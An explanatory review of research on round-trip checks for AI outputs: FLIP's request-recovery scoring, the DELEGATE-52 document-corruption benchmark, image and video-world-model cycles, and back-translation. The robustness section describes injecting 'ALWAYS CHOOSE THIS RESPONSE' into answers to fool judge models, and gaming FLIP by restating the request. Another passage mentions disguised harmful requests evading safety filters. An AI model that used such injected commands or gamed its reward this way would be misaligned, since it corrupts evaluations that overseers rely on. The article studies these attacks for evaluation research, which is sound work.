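| Group | Judge rates each | Judge sees all four | Judge compares pairs | FLIP |
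|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 19.5 | 27.3 | 24.2 | 59.6 |
| Factuality | 16.4 | 19.5 | 20.0 | 27.9 |
| Mathematics | 21.2 | 19.1 | 17.5 | 27.2 |
| Precise instructions | 12.2 | 18.0 | 17.2 | 23.3 |
| Average | 17.3 | 21.0 | 19.7 | 34.5 |

FLIP is much better at detecting answers that don't address the question than answers that address it incorrectly. It scores 59.6% on Focus, well above chance, but beats random guessing by only two or three points on factuality and mathematics and falls slightly below it on precise instructions. The result on precise instructions isn't surprising. Little in a paragraph without the letter u shows that the letter was banned, so a model inferring the request from that paragraph won't include the ban.

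These errors are only somewhat harder to spot in general. In Malik and colleagues' 2025 results, the best reward model scored 84.6% on factuality and 77.6% on mathematics, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scored 89.8% on mathematics. Even a Skywork reward model with only 0.6 billion parameters scored 58.0% on factuality and 71.6% on mathematics. It also scored 79.5% on Focus, higher than FLIP scored with any model in the study.

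The Skywork models learned from 26 million comparisons between answers, whereas FLIP needs no such data. Wang and colleagues advise using a trained reward model if a suitable one exists, and FLIP if nobody has collected comparisons for the task.

### How much better than a judge?

The headline claim that FLIP outperforms judge models by an average of 79.6% refers to relative improvement. FLIP scored 34.5%, while the three judging methods scored 17.3%, 21.0% and 19.7%. FLIP's score is therefore 99.4%, 64.3% and 75.1% higher, respectively, which averages to 79.6%. In percentage points, its lead is between 13.5 and 17.2. All three judging methods did worse than picking an answer at random.

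The judges fell below chance because Wang and colleagues counted ties and unreadable outputs as wrong, and small models produce many of both. When the results include only cases in which each method made a usable choice, the judges averaged 26.6% to 34.3% and FLIP averaged 40.2%. The headline improvement would then be about 30%, calculated the same way as before.

Nearly all the remaining advantage is on Focus, where FLIP scored 61.3% and the best judging method 40.8%. On the other three groups, FLIP was within about two points of the best judge, and on precise instructions it was slightly behind. The comparison isn't quite fair to any method, since each failed on different questions. Wang and colleagues argue that failures should count, because a system that needs a score can't use an unreadable output. That is a good argument for using FLIP with a small model, but it isn't good evidence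 that guessing the request detects errors better.

They attribute FLIP's advantage to a gap between generating and judging, which they expect to be wider in small models. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) give an example of such a gap in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*. In September 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Across several tasks, where chance agreement would be 50%, GPT-4's judgments agreed with its own answers 76% of the time, and those of Alpaca-30B, a weaker model, 60%.

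FLIP's results fit this explanation in one respect, because the smallest models gained the most. FLIP improved on the strongest judging method by 75% for models with about 1 billion parameters and by 27% for those with about 4 or 7 billion. But the consistency test shows only that a model's answers and judgments disagree, not which are right. FLIP also makes two changes at once. It replaces judging with generating, and it replaces the hard question of whether an answer is good with the easier question of what request it answers. The pattern across the four groups suggests that the second change matters more.

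### What larger models add

Wang and colleagues also tested six larger models, with 12 to 32 billion parameters. FLIP's average on Focus rose from 59.6% to 70.3%, but it stayed at 27.9% on factuality and fell from 27.2% to 26.3% on mathematics. This suggests that the low scores on factuality and mathematics are not simply due to small models being bad at guessing requests.

The same increase in size helped the judges a lot. Judges that compared pairs of answers improved from 20.0% to 32.9% on factuality and from 17.5% to 36.1% on mathematics, overtaking FLIP on both. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family got 59.2% on mathematics by comparing pairs and 25.7% with FLIP. It could evidently recognize many correct solutions, but FLIP doesn't use that ability.

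On Focus, even strong commercial models did about as well with FLIP as they did as judges. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, scored 77.7% with FLIP and 76% as a judge. Someone who already has a capable judge therefore gains little from FLIP on topical errors and would lose a lot on other kinds of error.

### When a false answer leads to a different question

Sometimes a factual error does change the guess. One request in the benchmark is for a list of 20 animated films from the 1990s. A bad answer includes several films from the 2000s, and the guessed request is for films "released between 1991 and 2005". This guess scores 0.19, compared with 0.38 for the guess from the correct list. The error was easy to catch because the request specified the decade. If the answer had named the wrong director for *The Lion King*, the guess would probably have been the same as for a correct list.

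The paper's mathematics example is less convincing because FLIP detects a difference in format, not a mistake in the calculation. The question asks how many billion protons someone would have to convert into energy to release 63.1 joules. Both answers give the same number of protons, but the bad one doesn't express it in billions. The request guessed from the good answer mentions "multiples of 10⁹", so that answer scores slightly higher.

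Recovering the question from the answer is a better test of facts when the whole answer should identify the question. In *InterrogateLLM*, Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024) asked models to name the cast of a film from its title and year. They then gave the cast list to a model, had it reconstruct the question five times, and measured how similar the reconstructions were to the original. If the cast was invented, the reconstructed questions should ask about a different film, or several different ones.

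The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, got 87% of the cast lists wrong. When it also did the return step, a correct list scored higher than an incorrect one about 82% of the time, where chance would be 50%. With three models doing the return step, this rose to 87%. For capital cities, Llama 2 alone reached 96%, because a wrong capital usually belongs to another country. For books' authors and publication dates, it reached only 76%, perhaps because even the right author and year can fit more than one book.

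Comparing several answers to the same question, as in self-consistency, worked about as well as using Llama 2 for both steps. The advantage came from adding other models, which are less likely to make the same factual errors as Llama 2.

Recovery is also a good test when the answer is supposed to include everything in the request. *Char2char Generation with Reranking for the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018) describes a system that turned lists of facts about restaurants into sentences. A second model tried to rebuild the list from each candidate sentence, and the system chose the first candidate whose rebuilt list matched the original exactly. If a sentence left out the price range, the rebuilt list would probably lack it too.

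For most requests to an assistant, being able to recover the request from the answer doesn't show that the answer is correct. Someone given a biography of Marie Curie can infer that the request was for a biography of her, even if the date of her second Nobel Prize is wrong.

### Choosing among answers and training a model

A score that is only slightly better than chance can still help choose among many answers. Wang and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, answer each question up to 16 times, and kept the answer that FLIP scored highest. On competition mathematics, this raised accuracy from 23.7% for a single answer to 27.1%. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, a less thoroughly trained version of Tulu improved from 54.0% to 62.5%.

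As a control, they measured the word overlap between the request and the answer itself, without first guessing the request from the answer. With 16 answers, this lowered accuracy to 22.3% and 52.3%. So the gains came from inferring the request, not just from favouring answers that use the same words.

FLIP produced a gain in mathematics even though it could barely detect wrong solutions in the benchmark. One possible reason is that some of Tulu's answers trailed off or solved a different problem. FLIP could raise accuracy by discarding those, without checking any calculations.

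FLIP also served as a reward for reinforcement learning. The model in training, a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, wrote eight answers to each of 12,000 real user requests. A small Qwen model scored them, and training made the answers that scored above the average for their request more likely. The table gives the results on five benchmarks covering reasoning, science, instruction following and mathematics.

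| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 62.3 |
| 1.7B model as judge | 63.5 |
| 1.7B model with FLIP | 64.6 |
| 4B model as judge | 64.1 |
| 4B model with FLIP | 64.9 |
| Developers' final version of OLMo 3 | 65.5 |

FLIP did better than the judge with both scoring models, but only by 1.1 and 0.8 points, which could easily be noise. With the 1.7B model, more than half of its advantage came from IFEval, where it scored 81.3% and the judge 78.0%. The same FLIP training lowered the score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 44.9% to 43.1%. This is roughly what one would expect from a reward that encourages a model to address the request but depends little on whether the science is right.

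### Scoring the real request

FLIP produces one guess at the request and then counts matching words, so it can penalize a good guess for its wording. Another approach is to calculate how probable the real request is, given the answer. A language model assigns a probability to each word of the request, given the answer and the preceding words, and the product of these probabilities is the score. This method needs no similarity measure because there is no guess to compare. The score is also q(x|y), the quantity inside the information-theory bound. However, calculating it requires access to the model's probabilities, which FLIP doesn't need.

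Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*, trained a model on text in reverse order so that it learned to predict questions from their answers. Gemini Pro 1.0 wrote 16 answers to each of 805 varied requests, and the reversed model chose one by scoring the request given each answer. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the chosen answer with one of its own. After a correction for length, the answers chosen by the reversed model won 32.4% of the time, compared with 24.4% for a single answer from Gemini. The chosen answers won 29.2% of the time when an ordinary model was prompted to score the request in the same way, and 27.1% when Gemini chose the answer to which it had given the highest probability.

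Bayes' rule explains why the direction matters:

p(x | y) = p(y | x) × p(x) / p(y)

All 16 answers are to the same request, so p(x) is the same for all of them and doesn't affect the ranking. What remains is p(y | x) / p(y), which is how much more probable the answer is after this request than in general. Suppose a vague reply such as "That depends on your circumstances" has a probability of one in a thousand after this request, and also one in a thousand in general. Its ratio is 1. A specific answer might have a probability of one in a million after this request and one in a billion in general, so its ratio is 1,000. Choosing the most probable answer would favour the vague reply, but scoring the request favours the specific one. (The numbers are invented.)

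This helps against vagueness more than falsehood, because a specific false answer can also have a high ratio. In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) prove that adding this score to the usual probability of the answer penalizes hallucinated reasoning, but they assume that the hallucinated answer makes the request less probable than the correct answer does, which is in doubt.

Their example of such an answer is a solution that ignores that a download had to restart. It leaves out a condition of the problem, which makes the problem harder to reconstruct, as with the missing price range. A solution that mentioned the restart but added the minutes wrongly might well pass.

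Yin and colleagues did find gains in mathematics. Using their method to choose among 64 solutions from QwenMath, a specialized model, raised accuracy on the MATH-500 set from 78.0% to 80.8%. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for secondary-school students, the score rose from 5 to 7 of 30 problems (16.7% to 23.3%). But they compared the method only with the model's single default solution and with a random choice from the 64. They didn't test choosing by the usual probability alone or by majority vote, so it's hard to tell how much the reversed model contributed.

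### Short answers and refusals

Because one-word answers reveal so little about the request, Wang and colleagues excluded the part of the benchmark that consists of them. They argue that FLIP is unnecessary for very short answers because a simpler method, such as exact matching, will do. But exact matching requires a reference answer. FLIP did beat the judges on short, medium and long answers, and its lead was largest on the long ones.

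They also excluded requests that a model should refuse. If someone asks for help with a crime, a helpful answer makes the request easy to guess and therefore scores well. They suggest reversing the score in these cases, so that a recoverable request counts against the answer. This requires first identifying which requests should be refused. It would also penalize a polite refusal that names what it is refusing, because the request is just as easy to guess from that.

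Inferred requests can still help catch harmful answers. A user may disguise a harmful request to get it past a safety filter, but the answer often makes the real purpose plain. Yerram and colleagues had their model infer several requests from each answer and ran the filter on those. In one configuration, this caught 8 of 11 harmful requests that the filter had missed in one set and about 35% in a harder set, while blocking at most 2% of harmless requests. The method suits this task well because filtering depends on what the answer is about, not on whether it is correct.

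### When several requests fit

Many requests can lead to much the same answer. Wang and colleagues accept this in theory but report "zero such instances" in their data, because a detailed answer leaves few plausible requests. That is hard to accept if it means only one wording would have produced each answer. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) instead assume that prompts and responses have a many-to-many relationship. They trained a model to work backwards from a response and produce several different prompts that lead to similar responses.

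In one of FLIP's own examples, the request is "Reasons for and against the use of the atomic bomb in 1945". From a good answer, the model guesses that someone wanted a balanced analysis of the decision to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki, in a neutral tone. The guessed request could easily have produced the same answer, but its wording differs so much from the original that the good answer scores only slightly higher than a bad one about changes in American public opinion.

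The scores are therefore more useful for ranking several answers to the same request than for judging a single answer. A user with only one answer, scored 0.38, can't tell whether it is a good answer to a long request, like the film list, or a poor answer to a short one.

More sophisticated similarity measures didn't solve this problem. In tests with four Qwen models, selecting answers by F1 gave the right one 37.4% of the time, compared with 36.1% for an embedding-based measure and 31.8% for similarity ratings from a 32-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues suggest that F1 does well because exact words matter in short requests. For example, "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have similar embeddings, but swapping them changes the request.

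### Answers that repeat the request

An answer can also make its request easy to guess by repeating it. Wang and colleagues reply that this is relatively rare and easy to detect, that answers that begin this way are often good, and that the guess still depends on the rest of the answer. But their figures show that only complete copies are rare. In a sample of answers from the OLMo model before FLIP training, 5% repeated the whole request, 29% repeated part of it and 34% paraphrased it.

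To test whether restating the request could fool FLIP, Wang and colleagues inserted a paraphrase of each request, written by GPT-5-mini, into a bad answer to it. For the judges, they inserted commands such as "ALWAYS CHOOSE THIS RESPONSE" instead. FLIP still had the highest accuracy, but it had started well ahead, so it could have lost more accuracy than the judges and still come first. The attacks also differed, and Wang and colleagues point out that models may have been trained to resist commands aimed at judges but not attacks on FLIP.

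The training run is a better test, because training could have reinforced copying if it raised the score. After 400 steps of training with FLIP, the share of answers that repeated the whole request fell from 5% to 2%, and the share that repeated part of it fell from 29% to 20%. Paraphrases were about as common as before, at 35%. So at least in this run, the model didn't learn to raise its score by repeating the request, though a different model might, or this one might with longer training.

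## What do edits followed by their undoing reveal?

Undo checks compare whole documents instead of requests. Laban and colleagues built a benchmark of these checks, DELEGATE-52, and published it in April 2026.

The benchmark has 310 work environments, about six in each of its 52 domains. Each has a real document from the web, such as a subtitle file, a weaving pattern or a non-profit's ledger. These documents are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long (tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads). Each environment also has a few related documents that aren't needed for the edits. For the ledger, these include a chart of accounts and the expense reimbursement policy.

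To get realistic edits, the researchers imagined people who might use each document, such as an auditor or a grant writer for the ledger, and worked out what each would ask for. Every request has a matching inverse, which gives 2,125 pairs of instructions, about seven per environment. Neither instruction mentions that anyone will reverse the edit, and the two steps run in separate sessions.

Before the main experiment, they tried every pair five times with each of two models and investigated the edits on which both models scored below 80%. Sometimes the parser had rejected a good document, or the instructions made it impossible to restore the original, and they fixed or deleted those edits. This makes the low scores more trustworthy. It does less for the high ones, because a parser that overlooks errors produces good scores and wouldn't have attracted attention. (The tests in which they deleted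 blocks of content would catch some of these parsers.)

### Scores after one round trip and after ten

The main experiment ran 19 models through relays of ten round trips, or 20 interactions. The table shows the average reconstruction score, in percent, for seven of them. The last column shows what the score would be after ten trips if every trip preserved the same share as the first.

| Model | After 1 trip | After 5 trips | After 10 trips | Ten trips like the first |
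|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 31 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 0 |

The top three models lost 25 points on average, which Laban and colleagues describe as corrupting 25% of document content. That may slightly overstate the damage, because they calibrated the parsers so that deleting a quarter of a document's blocks lowers the score by at least a quarter. A 25-point loss can therefore mean that less than a quarter of the content is gone.

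A model counts as "ready" for a domain if it still scores at least 98% after ten round trips. Python was the only domain where most models were ready (17 of 19). Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready in 11 of the 52 domains. About 80% of model-domain combinations ended with a score of 80% or lower.

Across all 19 models, the ranking after one trip and the ranking after ten have a rank correlation of 0.97. The researchers argue that short tests are a poor guide to long ones, citing GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5, which started almost level and finished 16 points apart, but that pair is unusual. Someone who only wants to know which model is better could run one trip instead of ten. A long relay is more useful for finding out how much damage to expect.

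All these models date from March 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have appeared since. Scores were already rising fast, from 14.7% kept after ten trips for the November 2024 version of GPT 4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4 16 months later. The exact figures are probably out of date, but the pattern of losses is still worth studying.

### Why the losses slow down

If each trip preserved 96.8% of what remained after the previous one, ten trips would preserve 0.968¹⁰, or 72%. Gemini kept 80.9%. Every model in the table did better than this calculation predicts, some by a lot.

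One reason is that most environments have fewer than ten edits, so later trips in a relay repeat earlier edits. To measure the effect of this repetition, Laban and colleagues compared ordinary relays with relays that repeated one edit ten times. They ran both on one environment from each of 50 domains.

| Model | Varied edits, 1 trip | Varied edits, 10 trips | Same edit, 1 trip | Same edit, 10 trips |
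|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 94.7 | 66.9 | 94.0 | 87.1 |
| GPT 5.2 | 94.1 | 66.0 | 92.5 | 84.0 |
| GPT 5.1 | 89.0 | 56.8 | 89.4 | 77.4 |
| GPT 4.1 | 86.2 | 51.4 | 88.1 | 73.9 |

When GPT 5.4 repeated the same edit, it lost 6.0 points on the first round trip and only 6.9 on the other nine combined. An edit seems to do much of its damage the first time. For example, if a model drops the comments from a ledger whenever it converts the file to another format, the second conversion has no comments left to drop.

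This suggests a better estimate for the main experiment. If each edit did damage only once, ten trips in an environment with seven edits would do as much damage as seven independent trips. That gives 0.968⁷, or 80%, for Gemini, which is very close to the real result, and 66% for GPT 5.4, which closes about two thirds of the gap. The timing of Gemini's losses also fits, since it lost 17.8 points in the first seven trips and 1.3 in the last three.

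The average loss also slows when some documents are harder to preserve than others. Suppose a model preserves half of its documents perfectly and keeps 93.6% of each of the others on every trip. Its average after one trip is 96.8%, the same as Gemini's. After ten trips, the harder documents are down to 52%, so the average is 76%, compared with 72% if every document kept 96.8% on each trip.

Some of the losses are also temporary. The individual drops in Gemini's relays add up to an average of 22.2 points, but the final loss is only 19.1, so the score must have recovered by about 3 points on later trips. Perhaps the model repaired some real damage, or fixed formatting that the parser couldn't read.

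Repeated edits still do some harm. In relays of 50 round trips, GPT 5.4's score fell from 72.9% after ten trips to 58.7% at the end, although the later trips only repeated earlier edits. Laban and colleagues are right that there is no sign of a plateau, but the decline slowed from almost 3 points per trip in the first ten trips to about a third of a point per trip after that.

Neither kind of relay matches the case of a user who makes 20 different edits and never undoes any of them. New edits bring new kinds of damage, so the user's losses might continue at the early rate. But a round trip contains two edits, so if both do equal harm, a single edit lowers Gemini's score by about 1.6 points.

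### A few large failures

The score declines smoothly on average, but within an individual relay, most trips change it very little and then a single trip lowers it by 10 points or more. Laban and colleagues call such a drop a critical failure. Critical failures account for 81% to 97% of lost points, depending on the model.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one critical failure in 38% of its relays, which lowered the score by an average of about 50 points in each of those relays. The other 62% of its documents had only minor damage. GPT 5.4 had a critical failure in 55% of relays. The better models have fewer critical failures and have them later. They aren't noticeably better at avoiding small errors, since these lowered every model's score by about 3 to 8 points over the whole relay.

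This makes spot checks unreliable. Only 6.5% of Gemini's relays had a critical failure on the first trip, so a user who carefully checked the first edit would usually find nothing seriously wrong and might then stop checking.

Some critical failures may matter less when a person reads the file than when software parses it. A misplaced bracket can make half a file unreadable to a parser even though all the content is still there. The researchers made the parsers tolerate common errors of this kind, and when they inspected low-scoring documents by hand, they consistently found real loss or corruption.

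The type of damage matters too, because a user is more likely to notice a shortened document than wrong numbers in it. To separate deletion from corruption, the researchers counted the elements in each document, such as the ingredients in a recipe, before and after the round trip. They attributed missing elements to deletion and the rest of the lost score to corruption. If nine of a recipe's ten ingredients come back and the score is 0.7, deletion accounts for 0.1 of the loss and corruption for 0.2.

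By this measure, deletion caused 70% to 73% of the damage done by the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for the two Claude 4.6 models. The method probably undercounts deletion, since a model that drops one ingredient and invents another leaves the count unchanged. The models differed less in a separate analysis that sorted individual failures by type, with deletion making up 28% to 43% of failures. In both analyses, the best models mostly failed by getting content wrong rather than deleting it.

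### Did the models make the edits?

Laban and colleagues checked whether models had skipped the edits by having GPT 5.4 judge 12,409 individual steps. It classified 93.8% of them as full or partial attempts. The model returned the document unchanged, returned almost nothing or produced unrelated content in only 3.0% of steps, and in 1.7% for the ten best models. The good scores therefore did not come from returning documents unchanged. Refusals to try do not explain most of the bad scores either, since the judge counted 82.3% of the steps as full or partial attempts even among trips that scored below 20%. Another 8% of those steps had become impossible because an earlier error had removed something the instruction referred to.

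The partial attempts are more of a concern. They made up 16.7% of all steps, and 9.5% of steps in trips that scored at least 98%. Because half-finished edits are easier to undo, the reconstruction scores probably overstate how well the models did. It's hard to say by how much, because the researchers deliberately sampled trips from every level of performance, so these percentages don't describe a typical relay, and the judge was one of the models being tested. A full attempt can also be wrong, like the misfiled train ticket, and detecting that requires checking the edited file.

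A low score can come from poor record-keeping as well as poor editing. Laban and colleagues make extensive use of *bookkeeping files*, in which models record a document's original order, and their rules require this record whenever an edit splits or merges files. Most users wouldn't ask for such a file, and it gives the model another task to get right. If the record leaves out two sections, the return step may put them in the wrong place even though the rearranged document was perfect.

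In a later clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Microsoft's researchers call the benchmark in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* a stress test of whether information survives, which agrees with the paper's appendix. They explain that their measure of corruption "did not include task completion or user satisfaction", though given the paper's title, many readers presumably took the scores as a measure of how well models do office work.

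### Tools, distractions and longer documents

In the main experiment, the models had no tools and wrote out every edited file in full, which gave them many chances to change something by accident. The researchers therefore also let four models read, write and delete files and run Python code. They separately tested the same models without tools and without the unneeded documents. The table gives the scores after ten trips.

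| Model | Main experiment | With tools | Without unneeded documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 77.8 |
| GPT 5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 | 74.5 |
| GPT 5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 | 67.0 |
| GPT 4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 | 52.3 |

All four models did worse with tools, by an average of 6 points. This is surprising, especially since the tools should have helped with distractions. A model with tools saw only the names of the unneeded documents unless it opened them, which it did about one time in five or less.

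Laban and colleagues suggest two explanations for why models did worse with tools. Using tools meant reading two to five times as much text, and models work less reliably with long inputs. The edits also require understanding the document, so a short program can't do them. GPT 4.1 used code for only 10% of its edits and usually rewrote the files, as it would have without tools. GPT 5.4 used code for 45%, and having tools hurt its performance much less.

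The tools were also very basic. They included no command for replacing a single passage, although a model could write Python code to do that. Microsoft cautions that the setup doesn't represent commercial systems, which it says can reduce the damage with verification and specialized tools. That is plausible, but the clarification gives no scores for such systems.

Two other papers from 2026 support the general idea, though neither used DELEGATE-52. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) tests small changes to configuration files. When a small model rewrote the whole file, 97.6% of its outputs changed at least one unrelated line. In the alternative method, the model proposes which value to change, and an ordinary program replaces only that text. The program made the right change and no others in all 415 runs. However, each change involved a single value, and splitting a ledger by category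 is much harder to reduce to a list of replacements.

*RevGuard* (2026) describes a system for larger edits to collections of documents. Before an AI agent starts, an "edit contract" specifies what the agent may change and what must stay the same in a particular version of the files. In a stress test with planted faults, the contracts let none through, while coarser patches let through more than a hundred. Attempts to replace whole files safely rarely succeeded. Because one setup failed, the results were inconclusive for the broadest version of the claim. Even when a contract protects a budget line that nobody asked the agent to touch, the agent may still make the permitted change incorrectly.

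Irrelevant documents did more harm over a long relay than a short one. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after one round trip and by 6.3 points after ten. GPT 4.1 did slightly worse without them after one round trip, but that is probably noise.

Longer documents suffered more damage. In a separate test with five kinds of list-like document, such as calendars and playlists, GPT 5.4 kept 91.4% of a document with about 1,000 tokens after ten round trips, but 59.9% of one with about 10,000. The researchers describe the effect of length as snowballing, because each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the percentage kept by 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten. The effect does accumulate, but more slowly than simple addition would predict, since ten losses of 0.7 points would total 7.

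Scores also varied somewhat with the kind of document and edit. On single trips, GPT 5.2 averaged 97.3% in science and engineering and 89.9% in the everyday domains. It did better on repetitive documents and worse on ordinary prose. Its average fell from 94.0% for edits that needed one kind of operation, such as sorting, to 82.6% for the few that needed five. Splitting, merging and classifying were among the hardest operations, but the correlations were all below 0.1, so the type of edit barely helps predict whether a particular one will fail.

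### Could a simpler measure replace the parsers?

Writing 52 parsers is a lot of work, so most people who want to run an undo check will look for an easier method. Laban and colleagues compared their parser-based scores with several general-purpose measures on 9,851 restored documents.

GPT 5.4, acting as a judge, came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.63. But about half of the documents were much shorter or longer than the originals, and almost any measure can detect a problem in those. On the rest, the judge's correlation fell to the 0.47 mentioned earlier. Counting changed characters, looking for shared sequences of words and comparing embeddings with a small local model each had a correlation of about 0.40. BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context, reached only 0.28, probably because it could process only the beginning of most documents.

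The measures also erred in different ways. Those that compare the text directly gave scores that were too low for harmless changes, such as reordering a list. Embeddings and judge models gave high scores to documents that looked right but contained serious errors, which is the worse mistake for a user who wants to catch damage.

These correlations use the parser's score as the ground truth, so parser errors may explain some of the disagreement. For example, a parser that ignores comments will disagree with a judge that correctly detects that they are missing. But once written, a parser costs nothing to run, while the GPT 5.4 ratings cost between $4 and $5 per thousand.

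*ConsistencyChecker* (Hong, Yu and You, 2025), an earlier benchmark that relies on embeddings, arranges round trips in a tree instead of a single chain. The original text is at the root. Each branch applies a pair of opposite transformations, such as translating into another language and back, and the text that returns is the starting point for further branches. Three such pairs would produce 3 texts after one round trip, 9 after two and 27 after three. Comparing texts at different depths shows how errors build up along many routes, whereas the result of a single chain may depend on which edit came first.

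At the third level, GPT-4o Mini scored 98.0% on translation, and Qwen 2.5 32B scored 85.1% on code. These percentages aren't comparable with those from DELEGATE-52, where the larger GPT 4o kept less than half of a document after one round trip. The tasks are different, and embedding-based scores tend to be high. The scores still seem useful for ranking models. For four of the five language pairs that Hong and colleagues could compare, the scores had a correlation above 0.7 with the rankings from WMT 2024, an annual translation competition.

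### Undoing edits to pictures

Laban and colleagues also tried a small version of their relay with pictures. They took six photographs, wrote six or seven pairs of edits for each, and tested nine image models. One pair turns the leaves in a photograph to autumn colours and then back to green. Gemini 3 Pro Image scored highest after one trip, at 63.2%. After ten trips, no model scored above 30.4%.

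The researchers conclude that image models damage documents far more severely than text models do. The pictures get visibly worse over the relay, but the comparison with text isn't fair. For text, the researchers insisted on edits with exactly one correct inverse. In the image test, one edit replaces chicken with salmon. The new picture doesn't show what the chicken looked like, so even a perfect editor could only paint in a different piece of chicken. Similarly, the instruction to make autumn leaves "more spring-like green" doesn't specify their original shade.

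The similarity measure makes this worse. It combines structure, overall colour and the difference between individual pixels, so it penalizes a convincing piece of chicken in the wrong place. Just turning a photograph black and white gives a score between 60% and 80%. A text parser, by contrast, ignores changes that don't affect the meaning. The low image scores therefore reflect both real deterioration and the loss of information that the forward edit was bound to destroy.

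### Returning to the starting view

Camera movements have much clearer inverses. A *video world model* generates video in response to actions such as moving forward or turning left, like a computer game. There is no single correct way for an invented street to look around the next corner, so there is no correct video to compare with the output. But walking forward ten steps and then back ten steps should restore the original view.

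Gu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *WorldCycle*, use this for reinforcement learning. The model generates a video of m actions followed by their inverses in reverse order. A tracking program follows points in the scene and measures d, the average distance between their positions in two frames. The first part of the reward is

R = the average, for i from 0 to m, of exp(−α × d(frame i, frame 2m − i))

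where α controls how quickly the reward falls as the distance grows. With two steps forward and two back, this compares frame 0 with frame 4 and frame 1 with frame 3. (Frame 2 is compared with itself and always scores 1.) Checking the frames along the way helps to locate where the video went wrong, which comparing only the first and last frames can't do.

A second reward has the model repeat the cycle up to eight times and compares each repetition with the first, since the same action from the same starting point should always have the same result. It starts only after 300 training steps, because the comparison makes little sense until the model can roughly complete one cycle.

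A model that ignored every action and showed a still picture would return to its starting view perfectly, so the full training reward also includes scores for following the actions and for image quality. Gu and colleagues also vary the length of the cycles so that the model can't memorize when to turn back.

The researchers trained WorldPlay, an existing model with 8 billion parameters, and tested it on 380 starting images. The tests used a different program to match frames than training did, so the model couldn't do well just by exploiting quirks of the training program. Some tests followed a closed path, such as a rectangle, where playing the video backwards wouldn't work. In the table, lower distance and higher action accuracy are better.

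| Test | Distance from starting view, before training | After training | Action accuracy, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short videos | 0.076 | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.833 |
| Medium videos | 0.092 | 0.038 | 0.695 | 0.878 |
| Long videos | 0.302 | 0.163 | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Combined actions | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.136 | 0.553 |

Combined actions, such as moving forward while turning, were rare in WorldPlay's original training data. Accuracy on them rose fourfold without any example videos of the correct result.

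The cycles account for only part of these gains. WorldCompass, an earlier version of the same model, was trained without cycles, using rewards for action-following and image quality in short clips. It already reached an accuracy of 0.829 on short videos, so adding cycles hardly helped the model follow simple actions. On combined actions, WorldCycle's accuracy was about 11% higher than WorldCompass's. The clearest benefit was in retracing a path. On short videos, the distance between matching frames on the way out and the way back was 44% lower, at 0.019 for WorldCycle compared with 0.034 for WorldCompass.

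The long videos show why it isn't enough to check only whether the model returns to the starting view. Training cut the distance from that view almost in half, but the accuracy score was still below 0.1. Comparing only the first and last frames would have shown a large improvement, even though by this measure the model hardly ever did what the user told it to. The low score may be partly due to the measure itself, since accuracy collapses between medium and long videos both before and after training.

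The method also works only for actions that can be undone, such as moving the camera forward, so it can't check an event like a glass breaking. Gu and colleagues suggest that conservation laws or other known end states might provide a similar check for irreversible events, but they haven't tested this.

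## Does round-trip agreement work as a training signal?

Round-trip agreement is an attractive training signal because it needs no reference answers, so a team can compute it for any amount of raw text. FLIP and WorldCycle both used a round trip as a reward, and both improved results on tests that involved no round trip. A team can also use the return step to write new training examples, or use agreement to decide which examples to keep.

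A rising round-trip score is weak evidence that a model has improved, because the model was trained to raise that score. The model also has to do better on an independent test, such as a comparison with human translations. It may also matter whether the model that does the return step is still being trained, because two models that learn together can adapt to each other's mistakes.

### Making examples by working backwards

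Translation researchers have trained on back-translated text since 2016, when Sennrich, Haddow and Birch introduced the method. Suppose a team wants to improve an English-to-German system and has plenty of German text but few translations of it. An existing German-to-English system translates the German sentences into English. The team then trains the English-to-German system to produce each original German sentence from its English translation. The back-translation step only supplies training inputs, and the team makes no round-trip comparison afterward.

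The English may be poor, but the German is real. For each pair, training raises

log p(y | x̂)

where y is the German sentence and x̂ is the machine-made English. Only y serves as the target, so the system never practises writing bad German. If "Die Frist endet am 10. Mai" becomes "The deadline end at 10 May", the system learns to turn clumsy English into correct German, which does little harm. If the team had started with real English and let a machine write the German, the system would have learned to imitate the machine's mistakes.

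This protection fails when the errors are consistent. If the German-to-English system only occasionally translates "Mai" as "March", the correct examples will outweigh the wrong ones. If it always makes that mistake, the new system will learn to translate "March" as "Mai".

In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, Attia and Fikri (2026) trained models to translate English into six languages, including Central Aymara, Wolof and Russian, and measured how much back-translated text helped. They compared the models' translations with human ones using chrF++, which scores the overlap in words and short runs of characters from 0 to 100. Back-translated text raised the average score from 33.5 to 36.2 for a model with 600 million parameters, and from 35.5 to 38.4 for one with 1.3 billion.

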